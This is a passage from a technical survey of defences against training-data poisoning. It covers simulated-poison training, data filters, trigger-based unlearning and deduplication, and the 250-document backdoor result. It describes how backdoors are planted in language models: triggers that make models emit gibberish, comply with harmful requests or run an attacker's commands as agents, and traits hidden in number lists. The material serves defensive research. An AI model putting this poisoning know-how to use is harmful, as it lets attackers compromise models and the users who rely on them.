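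The split probability s controls the strength of the simulated attack. With s = 0.75 and a batch of 128, about 96 images become simulated poisons and 32 become stand-in targets. A higher s gives the simulated attack more images to alter and fewer targets to move. It also leaves the model fewer unaltered images to learn from, which lowers clean accuracy.

### Comparison with other defences

Geiping and colleagues' most detailed comparison uses an 18-layer network and CIFAR-10. The developer reuses a trained network and retrains only its last layer. The attacker knows that network exactly and alters 500 training images, 1% of the total, by up to 16/255. The attack, Bullseye Polytope, surrounds the target with poisons in the network's internal features. Each setting had 20 trials, each with a new target and new poisons.

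| Defence | Poison success | Clean accuracy | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% | 8 |
| Simulated poisons, s = 0.25 | 90% | 91.24% | 31 |
| Simulated poisons, s = 0.5 | 70% | 89.83% | 35 |
| Simulated poisons, s = 0.75 | 10% | 88.64% | 40 |
| Standard adversarial training, 8/255 | 5% | 77.80% | 42 |
| DP-SGD, strongest noise | 85% | 69.78% | 8 |
| Filter: activation clustering | 0% | 91.34% | 7 |
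| Filter: spectral signatures | 0% | 92.09% | 9 |
| Filter: deep k-nearest neighbours | 75% | 91.94% | 209 |

Training against simulated poisons with s = 0.75 lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, while standard adversarial training lowered it by 14.2. Poisoning succeeded in two of 20 trials (10%) against the first method and one of 20 (5%) against the second, which is too few trials to show a difference between them. Two successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

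The DP-SGD result says little about properly private training. Geiping and colleagues clipped the gradient of each whole batch instead of each example's gradient.

Filters look for suspicious training images and remove or relabel them. Two of the filters stopped every attack with almost no loss of accuracy. Activation clustering groups images by the network's internal activity, and spectral signatures looks for images that stand out along the main direction in which the features vary. Geiping and colleagues point out that this setting is ideal for filters, because hundreds of poisons cluster around one target. The setting is also hard for defences that change the training, because they can adjust only the last layer. The researchers gave the spectral and nearest-neighbour filters the number of poisons, which a real developer wouldn't know.

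The simulated attack doesn't have to match the real one. With gradient matching as the simulated attack, none of the 20 real Bullseye Polytope attacks succeeded, and accuracy was 90.34%, 1.6 points below the undefended model's. Much of the protection also remained when someone later retrained the network's last layer on poisoned data with no defence; the attack then succeeded in 20% of trials.

### Training the whole network

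Filters lose their advantage when the developer trains the whole network from scratch. In that setting, Geiping and colleagues report that training on simulated poisons protected much better than filters against gradient matching with 500 poisons. The attack's success rate fell from 90% to 0%, and accuracy fell from 92.01% to 88.32%. Training took 4 hours and 14 minutes instead of 16 minutes.

Two later papers repeated this test with the same attack and the same number of poisons (500), and their results show how much the choice of s matters. The first two results columns come from *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) and the last from Liu and colleagues. Each cell gives poison success, then clean accuracy.

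| Split probability | 100 datasets, 8/255, 40 epochs | 20 datasets, 16/255, 40 epochs | 20 datasets, 16/255, 80 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25%, 92.48% | 90%, 92.01% | 75%, 93.50% |
| 0.25 | 4%, 91.48% | 35%, 91.21% | 15%, 93.27% |
| 0.5 | 1%, 90.67% | 10%, 90.58% | 10%, 92.83% |
| 0.75 | 0%, 87.97% | 0%, 87.97% | 0%, 91.29% |

Both papers propose rival defences, so there was no reason to overstate how well this one works. With s = 0.5, the defence stopped most attacks and lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.8 points. Raising s to 0.75 stopped the rest but lowered accuracy by another 1.5 to 2.7 points. A developer who can tolerate an occasional successful attack can therefore keep most of the model's accuracy by setting s to 0.5.

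Accuracy fell more on harder images. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* reports that simulated poisons with s = 0.5 cut the success rate of the Bullseye Polytope attack from 40% to 0%. Accuracy fell from 61.80% to 53.54%, and training took seven hours instead of one. The test used only ten poisoned datasets, so the protection is uncertain, but the accuracy loss is probably too large to be due to chance.

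The same paper reports that most of the 500 poisons had no effect. When the model was trained from scratch, about 8% of them, or roughly 40 images, were enough for the attack to succeed, and removing those 40 stopped it. An attacker can't easily tell in advance which images will work, so planting 500 still makes sense.

These effective poisons have gradients unlike those of other images in their class. The rival defence in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* drops such isolated images during training. On the 100 datasets, its mildest setting gave 2.7% poison success and 90.92% accuracy in 22 minutes, much faster than training against simulated poisons. Under the long-tail argument, dropping isolated images should lower accuracy, because genuine rare examples are isolated too. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points, and by 5.5 points when the defence dropped images more aggressively.

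### Backdoor triggers

For backdoors, the simulated attack has to include a trigger. Geiping and colleagues put a 4 × 4 pixel patch on 5% (2,500) of the CIFAR-10 training images. The patch was either random coloured noise or a Firefox logo. They measured how often the patch changed predictions on 1,000 test images.

| Defence | Poison success, noise patch | Poison success, logo patch | Clean accuracy |
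|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.89% | 79.68% | about 92% |
| Spectral signatures | 68.62% | 83.93% | about 77% |
| Activation clustering | 79.72% | 86.84% | about 81% |
| DP-SGD | 50.24% | 94.40% | about 69% |
| Simulated noise patches | 29.77% | 66.06% | about 92% |
| Simulated patches, optimised | 62.70% | 79.86% | about 92% |
| Patches from other images (CutMix) | 25.80% | 25.62% | about 91% |

The two filters that had stopped every Bullseye Polytope attack gave no protection here and lowered accuracy by more than ten points. Against the logo, DP-SGD did worse than no defence. The gap of almost 15 points is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. This may be because the gradients of the 2,500 images that share the same patch add up, while the noise hides the subtler features of the real classes. The clipping again applied to whole batches, so proper DP-SGD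 might behave differently.

Training on simulated noise patches worked well against a noise trigger but much less well against the logo, so the defence partly depends on guessing what the trigger looks like. Searching for the most harmful patch, which should in principle avoid the guess, took six hours and barely helped. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the search may have used the wrong objective or left out the patch's position. CutMix did best overall. It added no training time and lowered accuracy by about half a point, though the model still misclassified one in four triggered images.

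The method did better against a backdoor attack that hides its trigger during training. The poisons look normal, but their internal features resemble those of images with the trigger. Simulating the same attack cut its success rate from 55.59% to 24.78%, and simulating gradient matching cut it to 3.32%, with no loss of accuracy.

### Attackers who know about the defence

An attacker who knows about a defence can design poisons to get around it. Where possible, Geiping and colleagues had the attacker train a model with the same defence and settings, then use that model to make the poisons. The success rates for simulated poisons therefore already account for such attackers, except in the case of the MetaPoison attack, for which the researchers used ready-made poisoned datasets. MetaPoison succeeded in 10% of trials against the defence and 69.5% without it, but a version designed against the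 defence might do better.

They also tried running the simulated attack while designing the real poisons, but this made the poisons weaker, because the extra randomness hid the gradients that the attacker needed. The failure of an attack adapted to a defense isn't strong evidence that the defense works. Google researchers had a similar experience with instructions hidden in text that a language model reads. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that adapted attacks did at least as well as unadapted ones in 16 of 24 cases. In the other eight, the researchers suspect that the defended model misled the attacker's search but was still vulnerable to a better one.

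Other defences have looked strong until attackers adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adapted attacks that fully or substantially broke 12 published defences for language models. Standard adversarial training is also vulnerable to adapted poisons. It resists those made with an ordinary model, because they rely on fragile features, but *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) describes more durable ones made with an adversarially trained model.

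Filters may be especially exposed because, as Geiping and colleagues note, citing *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), an attacker can make poisons that score low on whatever measure of oddness a filter uses. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reports a test with text summarisers in which attackers poisoned 10% of the training data. A filter based on influence found 90.4% of the poisons, but only 73.8% when the attackers chose them to have a wide range of influence scores. A separate check of the finished models still identified every poisoned model. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made poisons for language models that survived 11 defences applied to the data, even when another model paraphrased every example.

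In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that some test images are much easier to attack than others and that clean models can help identify them. Geiping and colleagues drew their 20 targets at random, so a 0% success rate doesn't rule out vulnerable images that an attacker could choose on purpose. Only a certificate could do that, and this defence doesn't provide one.

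### When the poisons can't change

Sometimes the person training the model has the advantage of acting after the attacker. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) studied Fawkes and LowKey, tools that slightly alter people's photographs before they post them online. The altered photographs are poisons, meant to stop a face recognition company that collects them from recognising the same people later. Here the "attacker" is someone protecting their privacy, and the "defender" is the company.

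Anyone can use these tools, so a company can run them on other people's photographs and train its model on the original and altered versions together. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this with photographs of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 trials, one person altered all of their training photographs. An ordinary model then failed to recognise that person in 55% to 77% of new photographs, compared with 8% for unprotected people. A model also trained on altered photographs of half the celebrities had no higher an error rate for the protected person than for anyone else.

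Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore criticise poisoning as a way to protect privacy, and their results favour training against known attacks. They say their method is easier than adversarial training, because the photographs are already online and can't be altered again to counter the new model. A company can also wait for better models, some of which resist the old alterations without any special training. A single unaltered photograph online can undo much of the protection, because the system matches a new photograph to the most similar one it has.

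The researchers avoided losing accuracy by using the most accurate model for most photographs and the robust one only when the first model's confidence was low. The combination was at least as accurate on ordinary photographs as the best single model.

This advantage depends on knowing the attacker's tool. A developer who suspects a backdoor usually has no copy of that tool and sees no sign that anything is wrong, because the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs. Developers use simulated poisons to try to prepare for an attack they can't examine.

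### Training against flipped labels

Geiping and colleagues' simulated poisons keep their original labels. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, simulate attackers who flip labels instead. They use a support vector machine, a kernel method that classifies an input x by

$$f(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_j \lambda_j\,y_j\,k(x,x_j)+b\Big),\qquad 0\le\lambda_j\le C$$

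The weight λ_j measures how much training example j shapes the decision boundary, and the regularisation setting C sets the maximum weight. In each round, the program takes the 2k training examples with the largest weights, flips the labels of k of them at random, and adjusts all the weights by one training step on the flipped labels. It then restores the original labels before choosing new ones to flip in the next round. The model learns not to rely too heavily on the labels of its most influential examples.

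On 2,000 artificial points with clean labels, this gave 96.6% accuracy, compared with 96.8% for an ordinary support vector machine. With 20% of the training labels flipped, it gave 86.5%, compared with 77.1%. At the same 20%, neural networks with standard adversarial training reached 85.3%, compared with 78.7% for ordinary networks. With 25% of labels flipped, both kinds of network reached about 65%.

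The gain was much smaller on real text. Bal and colleagues classified film reviews as positive or negative, using features from RoBERTa, a language model. With clean labels, every method was about 91% accurate. When 40% of the training labels were flipped, thousands in all, their method was 86.4% accurate and RoBERTa on its own fell to 77.2%. But an ordinary support vector machine using the same features reached 85.8%. Almost all of the nine-point improvement over RoBERTa came from the choice of classifier, and about 0.6 points came from the adversarial training.

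Accuracy on clean data hardly changed in either test, so this kind of training need not lower it much. Bal and colleagues caution that the training may work less well against other attacks. The experiments also flip large shares of the labels and don't measure how much one label matters.

### Versions for language models

Simulating poisons for every batch takes a lot of compute for large language models. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, says the approach is more practical for fine-tuning and small models than for repeatedly training the largest ones, and most suitable when developers can anticipate the attack. Recent work on fine-tuning uses a method that takes less compute, in which the developer plants harmless backdoors with known triggers and uses them to weaken any hidden ones.

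Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, tested this on a dataset of 52,000 instructions with answers. The attacker poisoned 20% of them, about 10,000 examples, so that a trigger made the model insult the user or refuse to answer. The developer then added four triggers of their own, such as the letters "mn", each to 1% of the data and each paired with a string of random words. Training on both kinds of trigger led the model to represent them in partly the same way. In a second stage, the developer trained the model on 128 checked examples with the loss

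$$\text{CE}(x,y)-\lambda\,\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d\mid x_d)}\right)$$

The first term rewards normal answers to normal instructions. The second rewards preferring the normal answer y to the planted answer y_d when the instruction x_d contains one of the developer's triggers. Because the model represents the developer's and attacker's triggers similarly, unlearning the developer's backdoors also weakens the attacker's.

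The defence reduced the success rates of all eight attacks on Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, from between 36% and 89% to below 2%. Another language model judged the answers to 218 ordinary test instructions. It rated 90% of the answers as good after training on clean data, 58% to 88% after poisoning, and 77% to 89% after poisoning with the defence in place. The defence improved some of the poisoned models, but most remained well below the clean one.

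The defence is sensitive to the number of planted triggers. In a smaller Qwen model, poison success was at most 0.5% with four triggers but between 39% and 97% with six. Kim and Lee suggest that with too many triggers the model learns to respond strangely to anything unusual. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't measure poison success, so they would have trouble noticing this failure.

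Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *P2P*, leave the planted backdoor in place. They add a harmless trigger to 20% to 30% of the training examples and relabel them, so that "negative" might become "class 2". When the model is in use, they add the trigger to every input and translate the new label back. On film reviews with 2% or 5% of the training data poisoned, poison success fell from almost 100% to between 0.3% and 14%, and accuracy was generally slightly higher than without the defence.

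Both tests used existing attacks, so neither shows how well the defence works against triggers designed to evade it. Their poisoning rates are also far above the level that may matter for models trained from scratch, since *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports backdoors from only 250 documents. Timing may matter too, since *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes experiments by Anthropic in which backdoors already in a model survived later safety training, including adversarial training.

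## More training data

Collecting more data is perhaps the most attractive way to make a model depend less on single examples, because it usually makes the model more accurate too. For some models, each example provably matters less as the dataset grows. In other cases, an example keeps its influence however much data developers add elsewhere, and the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a simple backdoor in a language model has hardly changed as datasets have grown.

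### When influence falls as 1/n

For kernel methods, Bousquet and Elisseeff give an upper limit on the effect of removing one training example. The limit falls as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, if the penalty strength λ stays fixed and no input exceeds a set size.

Developers often lower λ as their data grows, because more data averages out more of the noise, so a weaker penalty gives better accuracy. This can cancel the benefit of more data for an isolated example. In kernel ridge regression, the prediction for such an example is its label divided by 1 + nλ. With λ = 0.01, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 lowers that prediction from 9% of the label to 0.1%. If the developer also lowers λ to 0.0001, the prediction stays at 9%.

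A developer can also lower λ without meaning to. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, study linear models that minimise

$$\tfrac12\|f\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,f)$$

This objective sums the losses instead of averaging them, so keeping C fixed is equivalent to setting λ = 1/(2Cn). With C = 1 and the squared error, the model fits an isolated example to two-thirds of its label, regardless of the size of the dataset.

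Membership inference against neural networks gets harder with more training data, but the attacker's advantage falls more slowly than 1/n. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) reports that tripling the training set from 10,000 to 30,000 images lowered the advantage from 0.130 to 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.317 to 0.194 on CIFAR-100. These are drops of 35% and 39%, compared with the 67% expected if the advantage were proportional to 1/n. Dedicated defences reduced the advantage by more.

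More data also lowers average vulnerability long before it protects the most vulnerable examples. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, found that vulnerability falls as a power of the number of examples per class, but that protecting the most vulnerable examples takes a very large dataset. *Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions, the leakage vanishes as the dataset grows, but that doesn't show how much data a developer needs.

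*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. Once the data exceeds this capacity, the models retain less about their particular training text. But developers usually enlarge the model along with the dataset. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the capacity is 0.18 bits per token at every scale, so increasing both together doesn't reduce the capacity available for the average document.

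### One example in an empty region

New data limits an example's influence only if some of it resembles that example. Suppose a hospital trains a model on records from 1,000 patients, one of whom is an infant, and later adds records from 100,000 adults. The infant's record may still determine the model's predictions for other infants. The long-tail argument is about lone examples like this one, and only records from more infants would remove the model's dependence on it.

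Peinemann and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for poisons, showing that a single example can be enough to plant a backdoor in linear models and some fully connected neural networks. The attacker doesn't need to see the rest of the data, but does need some general facts about it, such as the size of the training set and of the largest ordinary input.

The poison's required size depends on whether ordinary data varies in the same direction. In some directions it doesn't vary at all, as with a pixel that is black in every image. A poison of size 1/√C in such a direction is enough for a linear classifier, regardless of n. It also leaves predictions on ordinary inputs unchanged, so measuring clean accuracy can't reveal it.

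In other directions, ordinary examples can pull against the poison. The size that guarantees success then grows roughly as

$$n\,\tau\,R$$

where R is the size of the largest ordinary input, and τ measures how closely the poison's direction matches that of any ordinary example, from 0 to 1. With 50,000 examples and τ = 0.1, the poison would have to be about 5,000 times as large as any ordinary input. A developer who rejects or shrinks inputs larger than R therefore rules out the poisons that this proof covers, and by a wider margin as the dataset grows. Size limits also help in empty directions if the developer keeps λ fixed, because the sufficient size there becomes √(2λn). Clipping each example's gradient has a similar effect, since in a linear model a larger input produces a larger gradient.

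However, the proof only gives a size that is sufficient, so smaller poisons may work too. Peinemann and colleagues tested seven datasets of 1,000 to about 50,000 training examples. One poison made the models give the attacker's answer on triggered inputs, with at most a modest loss of clean accuracy. On three of the datasets, including CIFAR-10, the poison was no larger than the largest ordinary input, so a size limit during training would not have stopped it. The CIFAR-10 trigger was about four times that size, so a limit on the finished model's inputs could have blocked it. The researchers did not test whether a filter for unusual examples would catch the poisons.

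### The 250-document result

The largest test of dilution is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and university researchers. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisons at random positions. They trained three models with different random seeds for every combination, 72 in total.

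The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output (how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

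In the main comparison, larger models were trained on more text, and they may also learn more from each document, which could offset the dilution. But even when model size was fixed, the number of poisoned documents mattered most. The two smaller models gave similar results with half and with twice the text. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

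This is likely because ordinary documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on more of them does little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned examples.

#### Replications and objections

*SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern for a backdoor that makes an AI agent misuse its software tools. Over 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with four billion parameters, success depended on the number of poisons and not on their share of the data. Near the minimum number, whether the backdoor worked depended on the random seed. But the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution. *Gaperon* (2025) describes harmless language-switching triggers that worked in models with up to 24 billion parameters, but its developers planted 25,600 poisons per trigger, about a hundred times as many as in the gibberish experiment.

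The main objection is that gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model something complex, such as a policy for stealing data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than leading models.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a harder behaviour. They poisoned a model's pretraining text, then used clean data to turn the model into an agent that operates a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's program. They counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the harmful command. For a four-billion-parameter model and a rare trigger string, poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, or about 500,000 documents, gave a success rate of 20.0%.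 Using 2,500 poisoned documents gave 1.4%, even though that is ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish. Both figures come from single training runs. With a more natural trigger, poisoning 0.1% of the dataset gave a success rate of 92.7%. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the number of poisoned documents required for this behaviour would stay constant as datasets grow.

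*ToxScreen* (2026) also found that backdoors work better in some models than in others. A backdoor that caused misclassification worked almost perfectly in some models but at most 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. Attempts to steer sentiment worked in models with 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed in those with 7 and 70 billion. The figure of 250 is therefore best read as a result about one simple behaviour.

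Dilution does protect a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. It was approximately

$$\Delta \approx C\,\epsilon^{a}$$

where C and a depend on the model and on how long it trains. By this measure, the damage depends on the share of bad data, so adding clean text reduces it. A backdoor can survive the same dilution because its trigger is absent from the clean text.

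### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean data can even make poisons more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the model gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the original 5,000 lists alone for as many steps had no such effect.

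In the poisons, the name and the number task always appear together, so nothing shows which of them goes with German. The clean lists contain the task without the name or the hidden trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple ridge model, where the strength of the backdoor is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisons and clean examples, q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisons, and a and c reflect the penalties on the task and the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisons, L then rises from 0.03 without clean data to 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples, and unlimited clean data would raise it to 0.77. With 50 poisons, L could never exceed 0.03. The formula therefore fits the finding that the number of poisons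 matters more than their share, although Clarke and colleagues regard it as a simplified hypothesis. However, in their experiments, diluting the poisons so heavily that the average batch contained less than one did weaken the backdoor.

The effect of clean data depends on what it contains. Clarke and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that carried a white patch and the false label 7. The patch also made the classifier label 9.8% of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled 0s to 4s without the patch raised this to 60.5%, while adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered it to 6.2%. With either addition, the patch worked on almost every test image of 0 to 4, so the added 0s to 4s spread an existing backdoor to other digits. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions removed the effect.

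Clarke and colleagues also cite experiments in which clean data weakened the effect of poisoned examples. In one, a backdoor failed when poisoned examples made up less than about 5% of the human preference data used for training. Developers therefore can't assume either that dilution will help or that it will harm. A suspect dataset that seems harmless when a model is trained on it alone in a trial run may still create a backdoor when mixed with similar data.

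### Clean training afterwards

Training on clean data after poisoned data can weaken the poison's effect, but slowly and unreliably. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* also describes a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, at speeds that varied between the three poisoned mixtures tested. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports a similar effect for privacy, with examples from early in training being harder to detect in the finished model than later ones.

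In Hu and colleagues' experiment, later clean training did not remove the backdoor. With the more natural trigger, poison success was low before fine-tuning because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive instructions. Clean fine-tuning taught it that format, and poison success was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so the developer would have seen no loss of accuracy to suggest a problem.

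### Removing duplicates

A large dataset may contain many copies of the same text, and each copy adds to that text's influence on the model. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that if a passage appeared ten times in the training data, models reproduced it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once.

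Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original collection and on two versions with duplicates removed, then had each model write 100,000 passages without a prompt. The table shows how much of this text was copied from the training data in strings of at least 50 tokens.

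| Training data | Copied after one epoch | Copied after two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated 50-token strings removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

This tenfold reduction did not make the models worse at predicting ordinary text. On Wikipedia articles, removing repeated strings improved perplexity by almost three points, while random variation between smaller models was about one point. The cleaned models did worse only on test passages with near-copies in the original training data, where memorisation helps. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that deduplication raised the test loss of a small model trained on 100 million tokens. The test text had not been deduplicated in the same way, which may explain part of the increase.

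Leftover duplicates can also waste computing power. According to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), when 10% of training tokens were repeats, a model trained with the worst pattern of repetition performed no better than one trained on unrepeated text with two-thirds of the computation. Removing duplicates is therefore one of the few defences that reduce memorisation and also tend to improve accuracy.

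Deduplication doesn't protect every passage that appears only once in the training data. When Kandpal and colleagues tested membership inference on passages that a model had generated, the attacks did little better than guessing, on average, for those that appeared once. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of passages from outside the training data, the best attack still identified 10% of the passages that appeared once. Deduplication also misses some near-copies, which *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) suggests is why some heavily repeated text remains memorised. It also wouldn't catch poisons that differ from one another, such as the gibberish documents, which each contained different random text, or those of Hu and colleagues, which varied in topic and style.

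### Synthetic data

Developers can also have a model write new training examples, which may add kinds of text that are rare in the existing data without drawing on untrusted websites. But the German experiment shows that such data can carry a hidden trait from the model that wrote it, even when the text is only numbers, so a filter that looks for German would find nothing to remove. This transfer generally requires both models to start from the same parameters, as they do when developers use a model to train later copies of itself.

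Synthetic examples may also add less variety than their number suggests. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) finds that as models become more capable, documents with the same meaning produce increasingly similar gradients, so they act like duplicates. If a developer makes ten paraphrases of one patient's record, a large model may learn from them much as it would from ten copies. The model would then depend more on that patient, even though the dataset is larger.

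### Where the costs lie

More data usually raises accuracy, and Halder and colleagues note that a language model's loss on clean text falls predictably as its dataset grows. But developers must collect the data, check its quality and trust its sources. Collection is most expensive for the rare cases where single examples matter most. If a condition affects one patient in 50,000, a hospital that adds patients at random needs about 50,000 more records to find a second case. Models that must also resist altered inputs can need even more data.

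Larger web collections also give more people a chance to plant poisoned documents. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines content that outsiders add to other people's web pages. This content can pass through the usual filters into training data, so trusting a website's owner is not enough. If an attack needs about 250 documents regardless of dataset size, each extra source gives the attacker another place to put them. Using only trusted sources reduces this risk but may remove the only examples of some rare groups.

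## The parallel with robustness to altered inputs

Researchers have worked much more on making models resist altered test inputs than on making them resist changed training data, and they have long disagreed about whether the resulting loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The comparison is useful because both kinds of protection stop a model from using some information that helps with ordinary inputs. Papers on altered inputs usually report clean accuracy, measured on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them within a fixed budget. Testers can only try the attacks they know, so a published robust accuracy may be too high.

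### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which the loss of accuracy is provably unavoidable. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1. Its first feature equals the label 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise. It also has d weak features, each equal to ηy plus random noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small.

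A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the noise mostly cancels when a classifier averages thousands of them. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the average lies 0.03 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift this average to the wrong side, making the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. The first feature is safe, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

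A classifier that combines the features more cleverly can't escape the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the first feature is right with probability p and the attacker's budget is at least 2η, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95 and a clean accuracy of 99%, the limit is 19 × 0.01, or 19%.

The limit comes from counting mistakes. In 5% of ordinary inputs, the first feature is wrong while the weak features point the right way. A classifier that makes mistakes on only 1% of inputs can misclassify at most a fifth of these. Now suppose that an attacker takes an input whose first feature is right and reverses its weak features. The result looks exactly like one of the unusual inputs from the other class, so the classifier assigns it to the other class at least four-fifths of the time. It is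 therefore right on at most a fifth of the 95% of inputs whose first feature is right, which is 19% of all inputs. (It could also get some of the other 5% right under attack, but only by making more mistakes on ordinary inputs, which would lower the limit.)

Each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack, so in this task a developer can give up four points of clean accuracy and gain 76 points of robust accuracy. More training data doesn't raise the limit, because it applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the true distribution.

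In experiments on real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when the training set was small, particularly with handwritten digits, but lowered it when there was more data. When data is scarce, adversarial training seems to act as a useful form of regularisation.

### Two sources of error under attack

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

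$$\text{robust error}=\text{clean error}+\text{boundary error}$$

The boundary error is the share of inputs that a classifier gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. It can be large even if the classifier's clean error is zero. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly along a line and the labels alternate in stripes as wide as the largest change an attacker can make. A perfect classifier gets every unaltered input right, but an attacker can push any of them across a boundary. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

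Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second measures how much the output can change when an attacker alters the input within the budget r. The developer can set the second term's weight, 1/λ. The table shows results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 as this weight increased.

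| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raised robust accuracy by only 6. On handwritten digits, raising it from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy by 4.6. The clean accuracy lost for each point of robust accuracy gained therefore depends on the task and on how robust the model already is.

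### Robust learning can need far more data

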